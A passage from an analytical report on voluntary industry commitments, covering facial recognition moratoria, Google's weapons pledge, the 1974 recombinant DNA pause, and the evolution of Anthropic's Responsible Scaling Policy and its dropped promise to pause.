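
Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about voluntary programs. They drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, using accident statistics, regulatory documents and case histories. They conclude that voluntary safety programs can play an important part in governing advanced AI, because developers have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks, and that such programs need not burden companies excessively. They address their recommendations to national regulators and to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, where leading AI developers coordinate their work on risk.

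Nuclear power and civil aviation were chosen as cases where self-policing groups had been key to improving safety, so they show how self-policing works when it succeeds. Responsible Care should be considered alongside them as a warning that it can fail. Both successful industries also had a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors and the Federal Aviation Administration for civil aviation.

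Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes creating the missing regulator on the model of FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Every brokerage firm must join. FINRA writes the rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members, and can fine them or bar them from the business permanently. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, and members can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to the courts. Membership fees pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

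Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a new agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum and require every AI company above certain thresholds, such as for computing power or revenue, to join. In April 2026 every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged. The Forum's board would combine company representatives with independent directors. If a new model scored above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer would have to complete further safety tests before release. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing. Small changes to the tests could take effect at once, so the rules could keep up with the technology better than legislation can.

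Compulsory membership would mean that a careful developer no longer lost ground to a rival that skipped the tests. It would also remove the choice Responsible Care's members had between leaving and complying only on paper. The White House accord of September 2026 cannot compel developers to join.

The companies could write weak rules for themselves. The oil spill commission found that this had happened at the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote drilling standards while also serving as the industry's chief lobbyist. One industry representative said its standards expressed the "lowest common denominator". The risk would be greater with perhaps a dozen very powerful members than with thousands of brokers. Thomas acknowledges the risk and relies on independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. Thomas also argues that technology companies already shape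 policy through private lobbying, so a formal public process would be an improvement. Whether it would be depends heavily on the agency, which would need enough expertise to recognize a weak rule.

Some critics would rather rely on insurers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a company that pays for accidents has a reason to judge risks accurately, which an auditor paid by the developer may lack. INPO's link to insurance premiums partly supports this. But Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, less than the coverage on a single airliner, and that the government provides additional coverage because insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. The worst AI accidents could exceed any policy, so premiums would give developers too little reason to prevent them.

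The body Thomas proposes would need an act of Congress, so it would not help developers hold one another to promises before a law exists. It would also bind only companies within reach of American law. DuPont and its American competitors lost ground abroad when the United States restricted CFC sprays on its own, and AI developers could likewise complain of losing ground to rivals in countries without an equivalent body.

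## Facial recognition and weapons: products companies said they would not supply

Responsible Care and INPO each set standards for a whole industry. Some technology companies have made narrower promises on their own, to withhold a product from certain customers or for certain uses. Several of these promises concern facial recognition, software that turns a photo of a face into a set of numbers, called a template or faceprint, and measures how closely it matches other templates. A phone can unlock by comparing a face with one stored template. Police can identify a stranger by searching for a face among thousands or millions of templates, which is known as one-to-many matching.

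### Three promises in four days

In 2018, researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo, including IBM's and Microsoft's. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Searching a police database for a matching face is a different task, but the results gave civil rights groups evidence that such software could fail some people far more often than others. In May 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the United States.

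IBM acted first. On June 8, 2020, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", as quoted in the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Why IBM decided to halt all facial recognition development*. Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* that the company would also stop developing and researching the technology. Krishna's sentence was narrower, covering only "general purpose" software.

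Two days later, Amazon restricted police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service. *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* announced a stop to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", with no exceptions for particular kinds of police work. Groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the technology. Amazon hoped a year might give Congress enough time to write rules, but the stop was to end then whether or not Congress had done so.

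Microsoft followed on June 11, when its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition technology to American police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The company's written statement added that the law had to be "strong" (CRN, *Microsoft Won't Sell Facial Recognition Tech To Police*). The promise had no end date, so it could last indefinitely if Congress did nothing.

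Microsoft lost no existing sales by making the promise, because it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments. Smith did not say whether the promise covered federal agencies or foreign police, according to TRT World's *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in banning face-recognition sales to police*. Within a week, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released emails showing that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency.

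All three companies asked Congress to regulate police use of the technology, and Congress was then considering such rules as part of a police reform package. The ACLU distrusted the request. Microsoft had opposed outright bans on government use, such as San Francisco's, and the ACLU accused it of lobbying for weak rules that would legitimize police use. A permissive national law would also release Microsoft from its promise if Microsoft considered the law strong enough. Smith answered that if every responsible company left the market, police would buy from companies with fewer scruples.

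### Amazon's promise, as later defined

Congress passed no such law. In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice", according to the Reuters report *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. Amazon gave no reason and named no condition for ending the moratorium. It has now lasted more than five years past its original term, although the threat of a federal law has largely faded.

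Amazon's moratorium on police use of Rekognition is narrower than the one it announced on June 10, 2020. The announcement did not mention criminal investigations, but the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, bar use of Rekognition's "face comparison feature by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", except to find missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* checked archived copies of the terms. The moratorium was missing from the copy of June 24 and appeared, limited to criminal investigations, in the copy of June 26. Amazon has since described the narrower version as the promise it made in June 2020. The moratorium was still in the terms when AWS updated them in May 2026.

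The wording of Amazon's moratorium mattered in January 2024, when the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting Project Tyr, which uses Rekognition. Neither the department nor Amazon would clarify whether the FBI had access to facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The department's summary described searching images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information", and Rekognition can detect objects without comparing faces. Amazon told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation and that any suggestion it had relaxed the moratorium was false.

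The FBI could probably compare faces without breaking Amazon's terms, because the moratorium applies only to "police departments", which the section does not define. The terms also set conditions for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations, such as training its staff and telling the public how it uses the technology. They define such an agency as a government body whose main work is criminal investigation, arrest and prosecution, which fits the FBI. If the two phrases meant the same thing, the moratorium would ban almost all the uses that the conditions regulate.

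Amazon's promise also does not cover armed forces. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* recounts a November 2026 Guardian investigation, which found that an Israeli military department uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to use Rekognition, and told Amazon that it planned a facial recognition project. The findings do not establish that Amazon broke its own policies.

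Two other disputes concern police forces, which the promise more plainly covers. Charles Forrest, a former AWS account manager who is suing over his dismissal, alleges that British police ran Rekognition on millions of mugshots. AWS denies that it breached the moratorium. But according to Biometric Update's *Amazon firm*, the Financial Times reported that British forces kept and used the service after June 2020, though Amazon had never publicly promised to close existing police accounts.

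The other dispute began with an assault on a security guard in St. Louis in December 2020, six months into the moratorium. Detectives ran a grainy image of a suspect in a hood and medical mask through a regional system of more than 250,000 mugshots, which returned Christopher Gatlin as a possible match. Police had no other information pointing to him. The victim, who had a brain injury and said his memory was poor, first leaned toward another man in the lineup, then picked Gatlin after an officer encouraged him to consider details such as complexion. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the charges.

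In August 2026 Gatlin added AWS to his lawsuit, alleging that the system ran on Rekognition, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. AWS replied that its terms forbid such use, but that it does not know what the St. Louis police did because it does not look at customers' content without their agreement. If Gatlin is right, the police broke the ban while Amazon believed it was keeping its word.

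Amazon could probably find out more than this reply suggests. In 2025 reporters alleged that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian communications on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated using its own financial records, emails and internal messages, without opening the customer's files, and then disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions. AWS charges for Rekognition by type of request, so its billing records would presumably show which police accounts were analyzing faces.

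### IBM and Microsoft since 2020

IBM returned to police face matching through the exception in its commitment. In August 2023 The Verge and the British group Liberty Investigates revealed that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, for a national biometrics platform. The platform would match fingerprints first and faces later, for immigration officials and then for police. It would use one-to-many matching, which IBM had described in September 2020 as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

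IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise because the platform was not a general-purpose product and could not process video, which scanning a crowd would require. This is a fair reading of Krishna's sentence, but few readers of the 2020 coverage would have expected IBM to build a face-matching system for police three years later.

Microsoft kept closer to its promise. It wrote the promise into the terms of its cloud services, which prohibit the use of its face-matching features by or for American police departments. It later extended the ban to Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. The terms repeat Smith's phrase "police department", so they still don't clearly cover federal agencies.

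Microsoft's promise and Amazon's narrower one have lasted partly because they cost the companies little money. Microsoft gave up a market it had not entered, and police work was a tiny part of Amazon's cloud business. Both companies resemble the firm in the earlier worked example that loses so little money through its restraint that it has no reason to stop, even when a law becomes unlikely.

### Whether police lost access

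Police departments kept their access to facial recognition because they had mostly bought it from companies other than these three. None of the three was a major supplier to police in 2020, according to TRT World. Less familiar companies, including NEC of Japan and the European companies Idemia and Gemalto, dominated government contracts. A newer American company, Clearview AI, had built its database by copying billions of photos from websites and social media. Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that American police had searched the database nearly a million times.

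The promises may still have had some effect, though sales that never happened cannot be measured. Rekognition was easy to buy and needed no special equipment, so Amazon could plausibly have offered face matching cheaply to the many agencies that already used its cloud, and might have become a large supplier within a few years.

By January 2025 police were using facial recognition widely and often carelessly. The Washington Post examined records from 23 departments and found that 15 had arrested at least one person identified by the software without first finding independent evidence against them. Departments can also use the technology without a vendor of their own. Milwaukee's police admitted in 2026 that they had been using it through neighboring departments, without any written procedure, according to Biometric Update's *Milwaukee police sink efforts to contract facial recognition with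 unsanctioned use*. The department then suspended its use and gave up its plan to buy a system.

San Francisco had taken the opposite approach in 2019 by forbidding its own police to use the technology, whoever supplied it. A ban on the buyer leaves no gap for rival suppliers to fill, but it works only within the city or state that passes it. Lawmakers can also loosen such bans, as Virginia and New Orleans did in 2022.

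### Meta's face recognition

Facebook used face recognition to identify people in users' photos and suggest that users tag them. In November 2021 Pesenti (2021), in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI work, cited growing concern in society and the lack of clear rules from regulators. After the shutdown, automatic photo descriptions for blind users would no longer name the people in a picture.

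Meta had also just settled a lawsuit over the system for $650 million, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). The suit was brought under an Illinois law that has required companies since 2008 to get written consent before collecting faceprints, and that lets individuals sue. Meta was therefore under pressure from an existing law as well as from the prospect of new ones, as were the companies that joined the 33/50 program after facing enforcement.

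Meta kept the photos and DeepFace, the software that had produced the templates, so it could make new ones. Deleting the old templates protected people from a leak or misuse of that database, but did little to make it harder for Meta to return to facial recognition. In its announcement, Meta did not rule out a return, and it defended a "narrow set of use cases", such as verifying a person's identity and preventing fraud.

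In October 2024 Meta began testing two uses of facial recognition, which it described in *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024). The company would compare faces in suspicious advertisements with the profile pictures of celebrities, whose images scammers often use, and let people who had lost access to their accounts prove who they were. According to Latin Times, it planned to enroll nearly 50,000 public figures but left out Britain, the European Union, South Korea, Texas and Illinois, where it lacked regulatory clearance. In July 2024 Meta had agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its earlier use of biometric data. By September 2025 it was also using the technology against impersonators in Britain, the EU and South Korea.

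The 2024 uses protect people from fraud and were consistent with what Meta had said three years earlier. Meta's plans for its smart glasses went much further. In February 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal memo about a feature called Name Tag, which would tell wearers who was in front of them. The memo's writers expected to launch it when the civil society groups most likely to object would be busy with other concerns, as Campbell (2026) recounts in *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*.

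Engineers considered two versions of facial recognition for Meta's smart glasses, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognize only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other would recognize anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. More than 70 advocacy groups urged Meta to abandon the idea, warning of risks to privacy and public safety.

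On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that an app for Meta's smart glasses already contained inactive code for face recognition. Once switched on, the code would have turned each face the glasses captured into a faceprint and compared it with a database on the wearer's phone. It would also have cropped and stored unrecognized faces for later processing. The next day Meta released an update that removed the code, according to Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Meta did not say whether it had already planned the removal.

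Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist", and that it had not decided what to do, if anything. But besides writing the code, Meta had licensed face matching software with room for up to 10 million templates from another vendor, ROC, for internal work on smart glasses, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*.

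In September 2026, parents and children in Illinois and California filed a proposed class action alleging that Meta used their Facebook and Instagram photos to develop Name Tag. Meta calls the suit meritless and says it is not building a "universal" face database and that nothing has shipped, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* (2026).

Meta has not technically broken its 2021 promise, which applied to one system on Facebook. But if it releases Name Tag, it will again be matching faces against a database without asking the people concerned, the practice that made people uneasy in 2021. Name Tag would also be harder to avoid, because people could opt out of Facebook's system but a passerby cannot change the settings on a stranger's glasses. Exposure has held the feature back so far, but only because WIRED's reporters could read the code on users'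 phones. They could not have inspected a system that ran entirely on Meta's servers.

### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

Amazon and Microsoft made their restraint depend on Congress, which never acted. Scientists who had earlier paused some recombinant DNA research also set a condition for resuming, and it was met within a year. Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms, and it can be copied inside bacteria. In the early 1970s, scientists worried about copying genes from tumor viruses in *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, because an altered strain might spread disease if it escaped from a laboratory. The American biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed such an experiment after colleagues objected.

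In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and copying DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere observed the pause.

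The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. About 150 people attended, mostly scientists, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, mainly the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Participants agreed that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. In June 1976 the NIH issued official guidelines based on the same approach.

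The pause ended when official guidelines replaced it, as the scientists behind it had said it would. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but that included most of the academic laboratories doing the work, and those that broke the rules risked losing their grants. Companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in the late 1970s and passed none, so the scientists' self-restraint may have helped prevent stricter laws.

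The scientists could largely meet the condition themselves, since containing bacteria was a technical problem in their own field, whereas Amazon and Microsoft could not make Congress pass a law. The letter also assigned tasks to particular people and set a date for the meeting, which made it hard for the pause to drag on or lapse unnoticed. The scientists gave up little, because nobody yet had a product to sell and most of them expected to resume within a year or so.

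Critics object that Asilomar left too much to the people who wanted to do the experiments. The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, so the meeting dealt with accidents but not deliberate uses. The feared accidents never happened, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. The pause is therefore weak evidence that restraint prevented harm, though it is still good evidence that a moratorium can end as planned.

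### Google's weapons pledge

Google gave up AI for weapons over concerns about its deliberate use. In 2017 the company had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to leave, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that included a list of applications the company would not pursue.

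The list ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms", and any technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights. Pichai added that Google would still work with the military on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The pledge had no end date and no condition for ending it, and no outsider had a say in whether a project broke it.

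In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. In 2021 it and Amazon took on Project Nimbus, a contract with Israel that reportedly prevents both companies from cutting off Israeli government and military customers on their own initiative, even for uses that conflict with their standard terms. If so, Google gave up some of its power to enforce its principles four years before it rewrote them.

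Employees had won the pledge, but they had less influence by the time Google withdrew it. When workers staged sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, the company fired 28 of them within days and more soon after.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by citing global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape. Anthropic would also cite rivals as a reason in 2026. Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The new principles promise human oversight and efforts to keep the work in line with international law and human rights.

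This is a serious argument for building some weapons. A democratic government may need AI to defend itself or an ally, and if the best developers refuse to help, it will have to use worse systems or buy from less careful companies, as Smith had warned about facial recognition. The argument is a weaker explanation of why Google also dropped its promise on surveillance, which covered only surveillance that broke accepted norms. A company that wants democracies to lead would seem to lose little by keeping that promise. The general reference to human rights in the new principles may cover such surveillance, but it does not name anything that Google will refuse to build.

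In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its roughly three million staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google's 2018 pledge might have allowed this, since Pichai had not ruled out military work other than weapons.

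## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Google cited global competition as one reason for ending its weapons pledge. About a year later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a similar reason for dropping a broader promise to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind.

### Thresholds, safety levels and a pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic expected new dangers to appear quickly as models improved, so it wrote the rules in advance. The policy set thresholds for capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help someone create a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards.

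Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, after the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 applied to the models Anthropic already had. ASL-3 added stronger measures against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not know what much more capable models would need.

A model could cross a threshold between tests, so Anthropic set a schedule. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a full assessment was due whenever a model's effective compute grew fourfold, or after three months of smaller improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic also planned a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous.

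Anthropic made an if-then commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time, and the pause would have been a moratorium that ended once they were. In 2023 the company acknowledged that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", a line quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Anthropic described the danger in more detail than DuPont had in its conditional pledge of 1975, but it would still decide for itself whether a model had become dangerous.

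### The escape clause

From the start, Anthropic's policy had an escape clause, a term that let the company relax its promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, trace how the clause grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe soon, when Anthropic's own AI could help to stop it.

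A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government for regulation. The 2023 clause was for something like a war, while the 2024 clause also covered ordinary commercial competition, which was much more likely.

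Anthropic also loosened other terms. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement and allowed smaller improvements to accumulate for six months between assessments, instead of three. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. On May 14, 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, and it put ASL-3 into effect the same month. Anthropic said the main danger was many people getting around a model's safeguards, rather than an employee stealing the model. That explanation is plausible, but a standard constrains a company less if the company can narrow it just before having to meet it.

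### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24 without the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models. It separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures include a "strong argument" that a highly capable model will not cause a catastrophe, and security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had earlier promised to provide by itself. Anthropic wrote of these measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

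The company kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a roughly yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures.

Anthropic added two kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding public goals. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic announced that it had met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set the date and standard in advance. The Risk Report, published every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses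 only internally. An outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

Anthropic still promised to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. If it was clearly ahead, it would delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every rival with such a model had contained the risk, it would delay until it had contained the risk as well as they had. Neither promise covers what is probably the most likely situation, in which several developers are about equally advanced and at least one is careless.

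Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. In April it added that it might also pause in other situations, and by July the wording was that it "would strongly consider pausing". Another April revision strengthened outside checks by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. The July revision required Anthropic to share full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share more widely as the company grew.

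### What worked and what failed, by Anthropic's account

When Anthropic announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, it named several successes. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that check users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous material. It had put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Other developers had adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and by early 2026 there were 11 besides Anthropic's. Governments also asked developers for frameworks at the Seoul summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

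Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but its thresholds proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials end, more capable models are available.

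Government action was also slower than Anthropic had hoped, and Washington had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, the measures for higher levels looked too hard for one company to carry out alone. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easy definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5 and claimed to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

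### Why a company might not declare a threshold crossed

Another of Anthropic's reasons was that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. It can avoid declaring without lying, by giving itself the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a pause would cost the company $100 million, while staying silent carries a 10 percent chance that outsiders prove it wrong and do $200 million of damage to its reputation. Silence would then cost $20 million on average, $80 million less than the pause.

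Anthropic resisted this temptation in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that its models needed them. But those safeguards were feasible, so the case doesn't show what the company would have done if they hadn't been.

The threshold for automated research was harder to define. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that every other danger arrives sooner. Version 3.0 set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and Anthropic rewrote the definition in April and again in July. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

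METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a private version of the same report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR separately estimated that scores had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Both estimates were close enough to the threshold of 2 that a company could defend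 either answer.

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. By then, crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, so the announcement fits the theory that companies are more candid when they have little to lose by it. But METR's scrutiny and the legal risk of misleading investors before a share sale may have mattered just as much.

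### When a pause can hold

Anthropic's central argument was that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An example with invented numbers shows when this is true. Companies A and B can each continue, pause regardless of what the other does, or pause only if the other pauses. Each company values being ahead of a paused rival at 4, a joint pause at 3, a race at 1 and falling behind at 0. Both prefer a joint pause to a race because they consider the race dangerous. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

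| | B continues | B pauses regardless | B pauses only if A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A pauses regardless** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **A pauses only if B does** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If A pauses no matter what B does, B gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing, so B continues. A then gets 0 and would do better to resume. If each company pauses only if the other does, neither gains by resuming, because the other would resume too and its own payoff would fall from 3 to 1.

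But a race is also stable. If B is continuing, A gets 1 whether it races or offers a conditional pause, so A loses nothing by making a conditional promise, and the promise may never have any effect. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would bring together governments, researchers and rivals to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was feasible, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the company's offer to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". With more than two developers, a single one that continues can release all the others from their promises.

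A conditional pause also depends on how quickly each company would notice that the other had resumed. Suppose B secretly continues and A finds out after a fraction *s* of the period. B gets 4 until then and 1 afterwards, or 1 + 3*s* in all. This is more than the 3 it would get by pausing only if it can hide for over two-thirds of the period. Verification has to be better when a lead is worth more. If a lead is worth 10, as it might be in a winner-take-most race, B gets 1 + 9*s* and gains by cheating if it can hide for more than 22 percent of the period.

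A company might still pause alone if it thought a race was worse than falling behind. If a race were worth −1 to A instead of 1, A would pause even while B continued. The table also leaves out any effect on governments. Williams and Freund note that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted the collective action the company considered missing.

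### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI had already reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

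Google DeepMind took a position closer to Anthropic's new one. In its February 2025 framework, it treated some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them.

OpenAI's clause lets it relax if a rival is careless but does not oblige it to do more if a rival is careful. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does commit Anthropic to do more in some cases. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

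### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people thought Anthropic had bound itself. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the pause was the only commitment that bound the company, and that Anthropic dropped it before raising money and filing to go public.

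Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, responded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise. He had also written the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 paper in favor of if-then commitments, and another commenter questioned whether his position had been as consistent as his defenders claimed.

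The escape clause is only a partial defense. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It was therefore using its general power to rewrite the policy, which it could have used to change any term, rather than an exception that had come into force. Unlike most companies that weaken a commitment, Anthropic gave its reasons openly, but the promise to pause still did not last.

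Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which by its own account would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to understate the danger of its models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

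They also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting to such risks would cause less alarm than breaking a promise to pause. They worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without copying the new reports. They also noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

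They also argued that if the core problem was collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The company has since done so. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### What the laws now require of frameworks

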